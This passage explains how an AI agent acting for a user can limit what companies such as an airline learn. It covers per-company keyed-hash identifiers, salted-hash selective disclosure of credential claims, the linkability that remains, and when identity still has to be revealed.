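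Poppy's October draft provides for a different user identifier at each company, as Charles describes. The agent's provider could calculate one like this:

identifier = keyed hash(provider's secret key, user + company)

The airline gets the same result on every visit, so it can recognise a returning customer or block an abusive one. The pharmacy gets a different result and can't match it to the airline's. The provider has the key, so it can still connect the two results, and so could anyone who stole its records.

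Selective disclosure limits the other details that each company receives. In the common method, the issuer doesn't sign the claims directly. It calculates a hash for each one and signs the list of hashes:

hash = SHA-256(random value + claim name + claim value)

The holder then reveals only the claims it chooses, along with their random values. The airline hashes each claim with its random value and checks that the result is on the signed list. It can confirm the fare entitlement without seeing the employee's pay grade. If the hashes did not include random values, the airline could guess the pay grade by hashing every possible grade and looking for a match.

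Selective disclosure hides some of a credential's claims but doesn't make the credential anonymous. The issuer's signature, the holder's public key and the credential's position in a status list are the same each time the agent presents the credential, so two companies can compare any of them to tell that they dealt with the same agent. An issuer can prevent this by issuing a batch of single-use credentials, each with its own key and list position, but it then has to revoke the whole batch at once. More advanced signature schemes let the holder prove that it has a valid signature without showing the same one twice.

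None of these methods helps if the agent gives every company the same email address and payment card. The methods also have to leave some way to identify the responsible person, and whoever keeps that person's name in case a court asks for it could leak it.

How much the airline needs to know depends on what the agent is doing. The airline can let an anonymous agent search for fares and limit the number of searches. To sell a ticket, it needs the passenger's full name for US security checks, so hiding the employee's identity from the airline would achieve little. The second agent can compare hotel rooms without telling any hotel who the guest will be.
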